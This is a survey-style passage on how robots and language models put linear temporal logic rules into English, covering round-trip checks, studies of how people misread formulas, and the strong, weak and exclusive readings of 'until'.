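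Hahn, Schmitt and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Specifications from Natural Language*, ran into the same problem with G (a and b). If it becomes "Globally a holds and b holds", the reader can't tell whether "globally" applies to b. They insert a phrase where the bracket would open: "Globally it is the case that a holds and b holds". This helps, but it doesn't show where the bracket closes. The formula (G (a and b)) and c requires c to hold only now, but a reader who sees "and c holds" at the end of that sentence will naturally apply "globally" to c too.

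Prasad and colleagues give an example from their own Tutor of how recursive translation can mislead. The Tutor translates F (if n then G z) as "Eventually, globally, z holds is necessary for n holds". The phrase "is necessary for" puts the "then" part before the "if" part, so "globally" lands next to "eventually". A reader may take the two words as the pair F G and understand F G (if n then z), which means that from some moment on, z holds whenever n does. The trace {n} { } {n} {n} … satisfies the original formula, because n is false at the second position and a conditional with a false condition is true, but it violates the reader's version, because n holds forever after that and z never does.

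Better phrasing would help only a little, because the formula itself is awkwardly structured. F (if n then G z) is equivalent to (F (not n)) or (F G z), which is easy to put into English as "at some moment n is false, or from some moment on z is always true". The second form also makes it clear that the rule is very weak, since a single moment without n satisfies it. The shopping robot's program rewrites its formulas in a similar way when it moves "not" to the front. A recursive translator that skips this step keeps the formula's original structure in the English, and a learning program doesn't necessarily produce the structure that is easiest to read.

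Despite these faults, recursive translation is still used. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) describes a benchmark for programs that translate English into LTL. The benchmark's starting sentences come from templates such as "always φ holds" and "φ1 holds until φ2 holds".

### Neural networks and language models

A neural network can learn to write the English from examples instead of using fixed phrases. Cherukuri, Ferrari and Spoletini (2022), in *Towards Explainable Formal Methods*, made an early attempt. One of them wrote 54 formulas with English translations, and another checked them. No formula had one temporal operator inside another. The team turned the 54 pairs into 12,192 by swapping the letters that stood for basic statements, then trained a small network on two thirds of them.

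On the remaining test items, the network had an average BLEU score of 93.53%. BLEU measures how much the words and phrases of a translation overlap with those of a reference translation. The score is less impressive than it looks because the test formulas differed from the training formulas only in their letters, and because a sentence can share nearly all its words with the reference and still state the wrong rule. The network's translation of (c and q) U o stated that there must be a moment when u holds, though u does not occur in the formula, and it still scored 94%. Its translation of (c U q) and (o U q) left out the second half of the formula.

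The team's English translation of "until" avoids the word itself. For c U q, it says that q must hold at some moment, now or in the future, and that c must hold from the current moment to that moment. This makes it hard to miss that q has to happen, but the wording is long, and "to that moment" leaves it slightly unclear whether c must still hold when q does.

Later researchers used large language models to produce many examples, mostly to train programs that translate English into formulas. Pan and colleagues used a program to turn formulas about robots and coloured rooms into stiff English, then asked GPT-3 for ten paraphrases of each sentence. They trained a translator on the results. It reached 75% accuracy with at most 12 human-written examples, and 95% on average when they trained it on large human-written datasets instead.

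Their own sample output shows a risk of the method. The original command is for the robot to go to the blue room or the red room, and finally to the yellow room. One of GPT-3's paraphrases is that to reach the yellow room, you must first go to the blue or the red one. A robot that never moves breaks the original command but complies with the paraphrase, which only forbids entering the yellow room before visiting one of the other two. Both sentences are fluent and give the same order for visiting the rooms, so the change is easy to overlook.

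*VERIFY* is the largest dataset of this kind, with over 200,000 formulas. For each one, a program produced a recursive translation, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 then invented a setting, such as a trading system or a medical device, and wrote the rule in ordinary English. The formulas have nearly ten temporal operators on average, and the sentences average 55 words. Quansah and colleagues read 10,000 entries and found errors in fewer than 1%. A second language model, Llama 3.3, checked about 18% of the dataset and rated more than 97% of those sentences correct.

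These checks show that the sentences are reasonable descriptions of their formulas, but not that a reader would recover the formula from the sentence, because the judges could see the formula. A person who knows that the rule is G (if low then X (d U f)) will see nothing wrong with "the robot is docked until the battery is full", but the robot's owner has only the sentence. The human judges had also created the dataset and had graduate training in the field. Quansah and colleagues themselves warn that the two language models might share blind spots.

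One of their examples gives an idea of what a language model would do with the docking robot's rule. They put G (if p then (q U r)) into English as a rule that if a trading system reports ready, "check A must remain valid until check B is completed". On that model, the three methods compare as follows:

| Method | Sentence | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern | Whenever the battery is low, the robot will be docked until the battery is full. | The reader thinks the robot must already be docked when its battery is low. |
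| Operator by operator | Always, if the battery is low, then in the next state, the robot is docked until the battery is full. | The reader can't tell how much of the sentence "until" applies to. |
| Language model | It must always be the case that if the battery is low, then from the next moment the robot must remain docked until the battery is full. | "Remain" suggests that the robot was on the dock already. |

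The language model's sentence is the best of the three. It keeps the delay and makes the grouping fairly clear. Its flaw is the word "remain", which makes the sentence sound more natural but corresponds to nothing in the formula. All three sentences rely on "until", so none would correct an owner who thinks the robot may wait forever on a dead charger, or one who thinks it has to leave when the battery is full.

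Prasad and colleagues decided against language models for the Tutor, because a model might invent something and a student must never get a wrong translation. A newer approach, in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), has models translate English requirements into formulas and briefly explain which part of the formula matches each part of the requirement. The paper pairs this with a tool that draws formulas as timelines, so that people who don't know LTL can compare the formula with what they meant.

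### The round-trip check

With a language model writing the sentences, somebody has to check them, and a robot can't call in a logician every time it answers a question. The round-trip check is the usual automatic substitute. It has three steps:

1. A program translates the formula φ into an English sentence.
2. A second program, which sees only the sentence, translates it back into a formula φ′.
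3. A third program tests whether φ and φ′ are equivalent.

The third step is exact. The program searches for a distinguishing trace, and any trace it finds shows precisely how the sentence is wrong.

People who start from English use a longer version. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026), a program translates a sentence into a formula, the formula into a new sentence and the new sentence into a second formula, then compares the two formulas. A round trip can also be used to change a formula. In *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model*, Li, Tian and Zhong (2025) translate a first draft of a formula into English and back because they find that this enriches it. When a robot explains a rule it already follows, the round trip must leave the formula's meaning unchanged.

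The check would reject the network's sentence with the stray u, the one with its second half missing, and GPT-3's paraphrase about the yellow room, provided that the program in step 2 is accurate. If that program makes mistakes, the check will also reject good sentences.

### How well models translate back

The program in step 2 must do what Brunello and colleagues called an open problem, and published scores for this task vary widely. Pan and colleagues' 95% was for short commands about rooms. On the long sentences in *VERIFY*, the best model Quansah and colleagues trained found an equivalent formula 31.5% of the time. Quansah and Bonnah's specialised system scored 27.8% on the same kind of data, compared with 15.4% for the best general-purpose model they tried, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A round-trip check built on the specialised system would reject about seven in ten good sentences.

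The most thorough evaluation is *Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard* (Danso, Hasan and colleagues, 2026). They gave seven language models 306 English requirements from Greenman and colleagues' study and 141 from textbooks, and told the models which letter stood for which basic statement. Averaged over all models and prompts, only 24% of the answers were equivalent to the correct formula. About half of the answers were not well-formed, so part of the problem was notation.

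The prompt made a large difference. When Danso and colleagues had the models build each formula as Python code, the strongest ones got over 61% right, and the best single result was 72%. In code, a model has to state what each operator applies to. This fits the errors seen elsewhere, where the most common serious one was giving a temporal operator the wrong scope. Quansah and colleagues found the same pattern in 100 wrong answers from one of their models: 41 had the wrong scope, and another 28 confused similar operators, most often U with W. Quansah and Bonnah report identical percentages for a different system, so it is safer to count the two breakdowns as one piece of evidence. So models translating English back into formulas most often fail to restore the brackets that were lost in the translation into English.

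The seven models in this evaluation range from GPT-3.5-Turbo to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and most are old. Danso and colleagues also ran a small test with Claude 4.5, which got between 46% and 54% right on 56 of the requirements from Greenman and colleagues' study, depending on the prompt. People in that study also made many mistakes, with errors in 47%, 28% and 47% of the formulas they wrote from English in three successive rounds. Newer models have since replaced Claude 4.5, so its score is best treated as a lower bound on what current models can do. However, Danso and colleagues expect contamination to inflate scores, because the questions are public and may have been in the models' training data.

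### Why a misleading sentence can pass

Suppose the program in step 2 always finds the formula a logician would write. The robot's rule is d U f, and its sentence is "stay docked until the battery is full". The program translates "until" as U, as logicians do, and returns d U f. The formulas match, so the sentence passes, even though the owner who allows endless waiting understands it as d W f and the owner who expects the robot to leave understands it in a third way.

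The check compares L(φ) with L(φ′) and does not use the reader's set R, so it shows how the owner understands the English only to the extent that the program in step 2 interprets it the same way. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) similarly argues that no program can test whether a formula is equivalent to a sentence in a requirement, because only the person who wrote the sentence knows what they meant by it. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* also treats agreement between formulas as necessary but not sufficient. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026), reviewing earlier uses of the technique, notes that a successful round trip is not always a reliable sign of a correct translation.

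The way programs are trained gives a reason to expect them to differ from owners. In 2019, Brunello and colleagues suggested making up for the shortage of examples by generating formulas at random and writing rules to turn them into English. Much of the later training data was made roughly this way. In such data, "until" is paired with U thousands of times because a translation rule put it there. A program trained on the data learns the conventions of the program that wrote the sentences, and those are exactly what it needs to pass the check.

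An example from *VERIFY* shows how far those conventions can be from everyday expectations. It requires that if an exterior door opens after 10 p.m., the security lights turn on immediately and stay on until the door is closed. The formula uses the strong until, so if the door jams and never closes, the requirement is violated even if the lights stay on forever. A householder would surely say that the lights were working correctly. Yet a program trained on such pairs would return the strong until, and the sentence would pass.

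Brunello and colleagues' own lift example has a different problem. Their sentence begins "After the button is pressed" and describes what the light does next, but their formula has no G in front, so it constrains only what follows a press at position 0, not any later press. A program trained on this pair would accept the sentence as a translation of the formula, although almost nobody would read it that way.

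A sentence can pass without being readable, or even being English, because the check only requires that a program can turn it back into the formula. Quansah and Bonnah report that all 15 million of their formulas survived translation into their intermediate language and back. That language renders the weak until as "weakly until", which means nothing to most people but is easy for a program to decode. The Tutor's sentence about z being necessary for n is also easy to decode if the program in step 2 has the Tutor's list of phrases. A robot that just printed its formula would pass every time.

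With better models, the check will reject fewer good sentences, but it may also let more misleading ones through. A less capable model sometimes reads "until" as W, and the check then fails. Quansah and colleagues count this as an error, though they acknowledge that the English word can have either the strong or the weak meaning. For the robot's owner, however, that failure would have been a useful warning, because people do read the word that way. In one round of Greenman and colleagues' study, 29 wrong answers about whether a trace satisfied a formula fitted the weak reading. A model that always follows the logical convention will not make that mistake, so its result will be a poorer guide to how the owner understands the sentence.

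Traces can partly solve this problem. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) introduces a benchmark that pairs each sentence with traces that satisfy the rule and traces that violate it, so that a program can test its translation against them. The formula determines which traces satisfy the rule. If ordinary readers sorted the traces instead, using only the sentence, a program could learn to translate sentences back into formulas as those readers understand them. A round trip through that program would fail on "stay docked until the battery is full" if the readers it had learned from allowed the robot to wait forever.

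## How studies test whether a rule has been understood

To learn how ordinary readers understand "stay docked until the battery is full", somebody has to ask them, and the choice of question matters a great deal. Researchers have used five main measures. For the docking robot's rule, d U f, they would look like this:

| Measure | Question for the owner |
|---|---|
| Self-rating | Do you understand the robot's rule? |
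| Paraphrase | What does the rule mean, in your own words? |
| Judging a trace | The charger has failed and the robot stays on its dock forever. Is it following its rule? |
| Writing the formula | How would you write the rule in LTL? |
| Judging safety | Does the rule guarantee that the battery will be full at some point? |

### What each measure can reveal

Self-ratings are quick to collect and can show that people find a sentence unreadable. But, like the ratings in the shopping-robot study, they can't show that a reader has understood a rule correctly, because someone who misreads a rule usually doesn't feel confused.

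A paraphrase reveals more, provided that people don't just repeat the original words. But people tend to describe the case they have in mind and forget the others. One question in *Little Tricky Logic* gave a formula that requires a red light, whenever it is on, to be off at the next moment and on again at the moment after that. Some participants wrote that the light blinks forever. They had overlooked the trace on which the light never comes on, which also satisfies the formula. Greenman and colleagues suspect that these participants might have avoided the error if the question had also asked for one trace that satisfies the formula and one that violates it. Paraphrases also need human markers, who can misjudge a vague or badly punctuated answer.

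Trace questions directly test which traces a reader thinks the rule allows, one trace at a time, and a computer can mark the answers. However, a person who guesses will be right half the time, and a bare "no" doesn't show why the reader rejected the trace. The notation can also confuse readers, as it visibly did for 13 of 57 students when Greenman and colleagues first printed traces as rows of letters in brackets.

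A written formula covers every trace at once, and a program can test whether it is equivalent to the correct one. But this measure only works with people who know LTL, and even they can understand a sentence correctly and still write the wrong formula. In one language, the operator X was named "after", and some students wrote it between two clauses, as they would in English. The software accepted their formulas but gave them a different meaning from the one intended. The next group of students used the name "next_state" instead, which seemed to help.

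Judging safety is closest to what an owner needs to do in practice, but the answers are the hardest to interpret. Let W be the set of traces with the outcome the owner wants. The rule guarantees that outcome if L(φ), the set of traces that satisfy the formula, is a subset of W. The owner can only check whether R, the set of traces they think satisfy the rule, is a subset of W.

Suppose the owner wants the battery to be full at some point, which d U f guarantees. An owner who thinks the robot may wait forever will say that the rule doesn't guarantee this, which exposes the misreading. An owner who thinks the robot must leave once the battery is full will correctly say that it does, so their misreading goes unnoticed. An owner can also read a rule correctly but get a safety question wrong because they didn't think of a bad trace that the rule allows.

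### Separating mistakes from misconceptions

Greenman and colleagues borrowed a method from physics teaching, called a concept inventory, to tell misconceptions from careless mistakes. A concept inventory is a multiple-choice test in which each wrong option matches one misconception. For instance, a child who thinks × means "add" will answer 7 when asked for 4 × 3, so a test for that misconception would offer 7 as an option.

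To build such a test, researchers must first know which misconceptions people have, and experts often fail to predict what beginners find hard. Greenman and colleagues therefore started by letting students write questions for one another. In spring 2020, 90 students in an applied logic course at a private US university used a program called Quizius, which began with eight expert questions on translating English into LTL and eight on translating LTL into English. Each student answered up to ten questions per direction and added one. The program favoured questions that were already producing disagreement but also showed new ones. The students gave nearly 1,800 answers, from which the researchers identified 15 possible misconceptions.

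This first round had no trace questions. Greenman and colleagues added them later, partly because judging whether a formula is true of a trace is a different skill from translating the formula.

They tested the possible misconceptions in three further rounds:

- In round 2 (spring 2021), 57 students on the same course answered nine trace questions and five translation questions in each direction, all about a panel with red, green and blue lights.
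- In round 3 (summer 2021), 29 researchers who had used LTL before, mostly in formal methods or AI, each answered nine questions drawn at random from the same pool.
- In round 4 (spring 2022), 11 students from the next year's course explained their reasoning aloud while answering questions about a locomotive with an engine, a door and a headlight.

The last round was the most direct attempt to separate mistakes from misconceptions, because a researcher could hear why each student chose an answer. For written answers, two researchers developed eleven error labels, revising the list 18 times. They then labelled 28 formulas independently and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.91 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect). Greenman and colleagues point out that a high score shows that the two researchers shared the same biases, not that they had none.

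### Error rates in 2022 and 2024

In a second study, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (2024), Greenman, Prasad and colleagues collected over 3,000 responses from five deployments of their tests. Two were with students on a UK course about agents that program themselves, who had already attended lectures on LTL and on LTLf, the version for traces that end. One was with attendees of a symposium on LTLf or their colleagues. The other two were with students on a US course in embedded systems, first when they had only a textbook to learn LTL from and again after a lecture.

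This table shows the share of wrong answers in both studies. Greenman and colleagues gave no overall rate for the trace questions in 2022, so the figures for that year include only the wrong answers they classified.

| Group | Judging traces | Formula to English | English to formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022: 57 logic students | 12% | 23% | 47% |
| 2022: 29 researchers | 3% | 15% | 28% |
| 2022: 11 logic students, thinking aloud | 14% | 24% | 47% |
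| 2024: 22 students of self-programming agents | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| 2024: 18 students, same course a year later | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| 2024: 24 symposium attendees and colleagues | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| 2024: 31 embedded-systems students, before the lecture | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| 2024: 24 embedded-systems students, after the lecture | 20% | 39% | 63% |

In every group, people made the fewest errors when judging traces and the most when writing formulas. The format partly explains this gap, because a guess is right about half the time when judging a trace but almost never when writing a formula. If the beginners in the second-to-last row guessed whenever they didn't know, a 27% error rate would mean they didn't know the answer about half the time.

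The rows are harder to compare because the groups answered different questions. The students who hadn't had a lecture described only two formulas each, and neither contained "until". The symposium group did worse than the UK students, but many of its members had a 15-minute limit, and none had just been taught the material. In 2024, Greenman and colleagues also had less evidence that their labels were reliable, with kappas of 0.79 and 0.83 on a few dozen responses at most.

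An average over questions can also hide how common a single misconception is. In round 2 of the 2022 study, 23% of the English descriptions were wrong, but about half of the students showed the weak reading of "until" (the belief that the second event need never happen). A robot's owner typically hears one rule rather than a balanced set of five. If that rule contains "until", the error rate for "until" is much more relevant than the average.

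In both studies, people worked on toy systems with three on/off features and had no software to check their formulas. Greenman and colleagues suspect that more complicated formulas would reveal further misconceptions.

### The LTL Tutor

The study with the most participants used the LTL Tutor, the teaching website that generates its own formulas and English sentences. By April 2025, Prasad and colleagues had recorded 2,261 answers from about 254 users, and 530 of the answers (23%) were wrong.

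The Tutor automates the idea of a concept inventory. Suppose the correct formula is G (if e then F h), and the English sentence means that whenever a locomotive's engine is on, its headlight must be on then or later. The Tutor produces wrong options by changing the formula in ways that match known misconceptions. It might remove the G, so that the rule applies only at the first moment, or remove the F, so that the headlight has to be on at the same time as the engine. After a user gives five wrong answers, the Tutor explains the misconception that best fits them. It gives more weight to recent errors, so that it doesn't keep correcting an idea the user has abandoned.

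Unusually, many of the questions in this data start from machine-generated English, which is also what a user would read in a robot's justification. But a user who picks the wrong formula may have misunderstood the sentence, the formula or both, and the published total combines these questions with trace questions. The Tutor is also designed to ask more about whatever a user has been getting wrong, so the 23% doesn't show how people would do on a fixed test. Prasad and colleagues left out questions that ask users to put a formula into English because they had no reliable way to mark the answers automatically.

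### Judging whether a rule is safe

Researchers often claim that people can read and check temporal-logic formulas. A search by Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made such claims. No paper reported an experiment in which anyone other than its own authors had to interpret the formulas.

Siu and colleagues then ran one using signal temporal logic (STL), which adds time limits and numerical conditions to LTL, so that a formula can require a robot to stay within certain columns of a grid from time 0 to time 10. The 62 participants included members of the public and specialists in formal methods. Each saw 30 cases from a game of capture the flag, in which a blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home without running into any red players. Each case gave a starting position and a formula, and participants had to say whether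 every plan that satisfied the formula would win, some would lose, or no plan could satisfy it.

The formulas came in three formats. One was the raw formula. Another replaced the symbols with English words, put each condition on its own line and indented the nested parts. The third was a decision tree.

Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the formulas in the full set were valid, meaning that every plan satisfying them would win, so someone who always answered "valid" could expect to score about 50%. Participants leaned towards that answer. They were usually right about valid formulas but usually wrong about formulas that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan.

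The English format did not significantly affect accuracy, but participants tended to prefer it. A study that relied on ratings would therefore have favoured the English, as the shopping-robot study did, without revealing that accuracy had not significantly improved. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy, since participants were only very slightly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. The 13 who called themselves familiar with formal methods were highly confident whether they were right or wrong, though participants with more familiarity tended to score somewhat higher.

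Siu and colleagues reanalysed the trace answers from the 2022 misconception study to see whether the bias towards approval was more general. Those participants were more accurate overall, but the two groups of students had more trouble with traces that violated a formula than with traces that satisfied it. This could be the same bias, but it could also come from the weak reading of "until", the most common misconception in those answers. That reading leads people to accept traces they should reject, never the reverse, so students who held it would show the same pattern without any general tendency to approve. A test can separate the two explanations by also including traces that satisfy a formula but that people tend to reject, such as one in which a robot stays on its dock after its battery is full.

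Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tried to improve people's performance by making them look for examples. Their 55 participants, again mostly from the general public, played a similar game and each judged ten formulas, with only two options, valid and invalid. The formulas used words such as ALWAYS, EVENTUALLY and NOT, and phrases like "from time A to time B".

A control group gave answers without drawing paths. The other participants had to draw three paths on the grid that satisfied a formula and won before they could call it valid, or one path that satisfied it and lost before they could call it invalid. Some of these participants received immediate feedback if a path didn't satisfy the formula, and others received none.

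After Hurley and colleagues excluded eight people who had evidently given up, average accuracy was 65%, where guessing would give 50%. People who drew paths spent about twice as long on the task as the control group but were not significantly more accurate (66% without feedback and 67% with it, compared with 62% for the control group). Confidence again did not predict accuracy. Hurley and colleagues did not find the approval bias, since accuracy on valid and invalid formulas did not differ significantly.

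The paths are a more direct measure of understanding than the verdicts. Without feedback, 34% of the paths that participants drew did not satisfy the formula, although the instructions required them to and a satisfying path always existed. Some paths were off by a single time step, while others ignored whole parts of the formula or were too short to mean anything, so some participants misread the formulas and others hardly tried.

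Other participants drew correct paths and still gave the wrong verdict. On invalid formulas, people who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn paths that satisfied the formula than people who answered correctly. They had found examples of the robot obeying its rule and winning, and concluded that it would always win. They failed to look for counterexamples, which can happen even when a reader understands the rule perfectly. One participant had a good way to avoid this mistake. They imagined that the robot was trying to get caught and asked whether the rule would allow it.

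These accuracy figures therefore don't measure how often people misread a rule. The formulas were also long, with 43 to 97 symbols in the second study, and participants had to consider every path a formula allowed before judging it. An owner who hears "stay docked until the battery is full" has far less to keep track of.

### Notation and English

Other experiments have compared ways of writing the same rules. *On the Understandability of Temporal Properties Formalized in Linear Temporal Logic* (Czepa and Zdun, 2020) reports two experiments with 216 participants in total. Each participant worked with one of three notations: a language for querying streams of events, the catalogue of patterns that Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett began in the 1990s, or LTL. In both experiments, the patterns were the easiest to understand and LTL was the hardest. Czepa, Amiri and colleagues had 215 participants write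 rules in the same three notations. Those who used the patterns were the most accurate overall, though more advanced users did about equally well with the event language.

These results seem to conflict with the capture-the-flag study, in which English made no difference to accuracy. One possible explanation is that the English in that study replaced a formula's symbols one at a time and kept its structure, whereas a pattern names a whole formula. "The robot responds to every spill" saves the reader from combining an "always", an "if" and an "eventually". If that explanation is right, a robot would explain its rules better by recognising patterns in them than by swapping symbols for words. However, the tasks in the studies were very different, and a robot can only use a pattern if one fits its formula.

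English can also introduce errors. Hurley and colleagues chose not to translate their formulas into ordinary English, partly because of experiments by Rick Vinter and colleagues in the 1990s. In those experiments, people reading specifications in natural language relied on everyday habits of reasoning, even when the sentences contained explicit logical words. Vinter also found such habits among computer scientists reading specifications in Z, a formal language, especially when the specifications were about real-world things. Years of experience predicted accurate reading better than the type of training did.

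The study that comes closest to testing how people read English rules is *How Do Practitioners Interpret Conditionals in Requirements?* (2021). It gave people who work with software requirements a number of conditional sentences and asked how the two parts were related in time. Across all the sentences, 37% of answers put the second part at some later time ("eventually"), 30% put it at the same time as the first ("during"), and 20% put it immediately afterwards ("next state"). In LTL, those readings correspond roughly to three different rules:

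- G (if p then F q)
- G (if p then q)
- G (if p then X q)

Respondents largely agreed about some sentences and were divided over others. The study concludes that no single formula can represent conditionals in general. Its sentences were not written to express formulas, so there were no right answers. A robot's sentence does express a formula, so if its readers are divided in the same way, some of them must be wrong.

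### What carries over to a robot's owner

Unlike nearly all of these participants, the owner of a docking robot reads an English sentence instead of a formula and has probably never studied logic. The misconception studies tested people who had studied LTL, or at least read a textbook chapter on it. The STL studies included members of the public, but taught them the notation and gave them formulas. The requirements study used English sentences, but its respondents were professionals, and people, not a program, had written the sentences.

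The percentages in the table above therefore don't measure how often owners will misread a robot's English. The high error rates for writing formulas include mistakes an owner can't make, such as getting the brackets wrong or forgetting to write G at the front, so they are a poor estimate of how often people misread English. The rates for describing formulas in English measure whether people can translate a formula into English, which a robot does itself.

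The content of the misconceptions is more likely to carry over, because much of the wording was the same. The logic students in rounds 2 and 4 saw the operators U and F written as English words, as in "Red until Blue" and "eventually Red". If people who had attended lectures on the exact meaning of "until" still misunderstood it, owners who know only the everyday word are unlikely to do better. Their error rate might be much higher, though no study here measured it.

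Robot owners may also have misconceptions that training removes. In 2020, students' answers suggested that some people took X to cover several moments, so that "in three steps, the light is on" would mean that it stays on for all three. This misreading almost disappeared in the later rounds of the 2022 study, and the researchers dropped it from their list. It reappeared in the 2024 study among the embedded-systems students, who were new to LTL. Greenman and colleagues think it may be easy to correct, but a robot's owner will not usually have had anyone to correct it.

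An owner can also reasonably read a sentence differently from its formula. In round 2 of the 2022 study, one question included the phrase "Blue will turn on". The study team meant that the blue light would be on, now or later, but some students thought it had to be off first and then come on. The team labelled such answers separately, as "reasonable variant", and found 18 in that round. After they reworded the questions, only one appeared among the researchers who took part in round 3. In a test of logic, it makes sense to blame the question for such answers. But when a robot justifies itself in English, they count as misreadings, because the robot follows the formula and its owner has only the sentence.

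## What people take "until" to mean

The weak and exclusive readings of "until" differ from the strong until that LTL uses, but LTL can express all three:

- Strong until, x U y: the standard operator, which requires y to happen but leaves x free from then on.
- Weak until, (x U y) or G x: the same, except that y need never happen if x holds forever.
- The exclusive reading, x U (not x and y): there is a first moment when x is false, and y is true at that moment.

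For the docking robot, whose rule is d U f, the three formulas classify the four familiar cases like this:

| What the robot does | Strong: d U f | Weak: (d U f) or G d | Exclusive: d U (not d and f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charges, then leaves: {d} {d} {f} {f} { } … | complies | complies | complies |
| Never charges, stays forever: {d} {d} {d} {d} {d} … | violates | complies | violates |
| Charges and stays: {d} {d} {d, f} {d, f} {d, f} … | complies | complies | violates |
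| Leaves before charging: {d} { } {d} {f} { } … | violates | violates | violates |

Every trace that satisfies the exclusive formula also satisfies the strong one, and every trace that satisfies the strong one also satisfies the weak one.

The two misreadings combined give the formula (d U (not d and f)) or G (d and not f). The second part can't be just G d, because G d is also true of a robot that charges and then stays put, and an owner with both misreadings would reject that behavior.

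The exclusive formula is slightly more lenient than it sounds. On the trace {d} {d} {d, f} {f} …, the battery is full at position 2, but the robot doesn't leave until position 3. The formula accepts this because the battery is still full when the robot is first off the dock. An owner who expects the robot to be gone at the moment the battery becomes full has a stricter rule in mind: (d and not f) U (f and not d).

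### How often people made each error

Greenman and colleagues looked for both misreadings in their two studies. The table below shows how many wrong answers they attributed to each. The first three groups are from the 2022 study and the other five from the 2024 study.

| Group | Weak: judging traces | Weak: describing formulas | Exclusive: judging traces | Exclusive: describing formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
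| 57 logic students | 29 | 26 | 9 | 15 |
| 29 researchers | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 logic students, thinking aloud | 9 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 22 students of self-programming agents | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 18 students, same course a year later | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 24 symposium attendees and colleagues | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 31 embedded-systems students, before the lecture | 15 | no "until" question | 8 | no "until" question |
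| 24 embedded-systems students, after the lecture | 9 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

The weak reading was the more common error overall. One trace question used the formula "Red until Blue". In their slides for *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman and colleagues describe the mistake as believing that the blue light may stay off, and note that even researchers made it. In the 2022 study, they report shares of half of the first group and 9 of the 11 students who thought aloud. These figures appear in their discussion of the English descriptions but match the trace questions.

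The students' trace errors are unlikely to be guesses, because the 57 also explained their answers in writing and the 11 explained theirs aloud. The researchers didn't explain their trace answers, so their two errors could be slips. But each researcher saw only four of the nine trace questions, chosen at random, so only about 13 of the 29 would have seen any given question, which makes the error rate about two in 13 rather than two in 29.

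The 2024 counts suggest that teaching helps. The 40 students on the self-programming agents course, who had attended LTL lectures and done an earlier test as homework, made four weak errors and three exclusive errors in total. If each wrong trace answer came from a different student, the share of embedded-systems students with the weak reading fell from 48% before the lecture to 38% after it, and the share with the exclusive reading fell from 26% to 21%. These percentages are rough because the two tests had different questions, and because the first sometimes paired one formula with several traces, so a student could make the same error more than once.

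One formula from the 2022 study separates the readings particularly well: `(Red until Blue) and always Red`. It means that the red light is always on and the blue light is on at some point. Someone with the weak reading will think the first half adds nothing, since a red light that never goes off already satisfies the weak until, and will answer "Red is always on". Someone with the exclusive reading will think the first half requires the red light to go off, which contradicts the second half. One of the wrong answers in the slides, "This statement can never be satisfied", fits the exclusive reading.

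When people wrote formulas themselves, Greenman and colleagues found only two weak errors and no exclusive ones across both studies. They did not conclude that people understood the operator, because participants in the 2022 study misused it in many other ways.

### When the awaited event never comes

Linguists were studying "until" long before anyone tested students on it, but they mostly discuss sentences such as "The princess slept until midnight". Midnight always comes, so the strong and weak readings of such sentences are equivalent.

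*UNTIL, Aspect, and Negation* (Giannakidou 2002) takes up Henriëtte de Swart's 1996 definition of "until", which has two main conditions. There must be a time that fits the words after "until", and the state that the verb describes must hold at every moment from some starting point up to, but not including, that time. This is very close to the definition of U in temporal logic. Scheffler (2006) similarly explains that the state holds at all times before an endpoint, and that the event in the "until" clause takes place at that endpoint. On this account, the English word has the strong meaning, which requires the endpoint to occur.

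The definition works well for reports about the past. If Mary played the piano until John opened the door, then John did open the door. But a rule can concern an event that may never happen, and many ordinary rules make sense only on the weak reading. *Expletive negation and the decomposition of only* translates one Hebrew example as "A man is innocent until proven guilty". With a strong until, this would mean that everybody is eventually proven guilty. Another example in the paper is a strike that will continue until the workers' demands are met. If the employer never gives in and the strikers never go back to work, nobody would accuse the strikers of breaking their word.

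Even LTL teaching material contains rules like this. *Eventually, Understanding*, a set of slides by Prasad, Greenman and colleagues about their research, includes "not(cookie) until homework-done" among its introductory formulas. In LTL, a child who never does the homework violates this formula, even if the child never gets a cookie. Most parents would say the child had not broken the rule about cookies, though perhaps a separate rule about homework.

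These examples suggest why the weak reading comes so easily. In an English rule, the main clause usually gives the duty, and the "until" clause only describes when the duty ends. "Stay docked until the battery is full" sounds like an instruction about docking, while charging just happens to the robot in the meantime. If the charger fails, an owner will naturally think the robot has done its part by staying where it is, even though the formula makes both clauses equally binding.

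### Whether the first condition has to stop

The exclusive reading raises the question of whether "until" asserts a change or merely suggests one. If someone says that the princess slept until midnight, most listeners would assume that she woke up then. Linguists test whether a sentence asserts something by checking whether the speaker can take it back without contradiction. "She worked until noon, and in fact all day" is a little surprising but coherent, so the first half can't have asserted that she stopped at noon. Giannakidou's example is a princess who slept until midnight and in fact woke up only at two in the morning. Giannakidou concludes that the change at midnight is at most an implicature, something listeners infer from what the speaker chose to say.

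Giannakidou goes one step further than de Swart. Since the sentence doesn't imply that the sleeping had stopped by midnight, she counts midnight as part of the time the princess was asleep. For the docking robot, this would give d U (d and f), under which the robot must still be docked at a moment when the battery is full. That is nearly the opposite of the exclusive reading. The first trace in the table, {d} {d} {f} {f} { } …, would violate this formula, because the robot has already left at the first moment when its battery is full. A single instant rarely matters in everyday life, but a trace consists of separate moments, so the formula has to specify what holds at each one.

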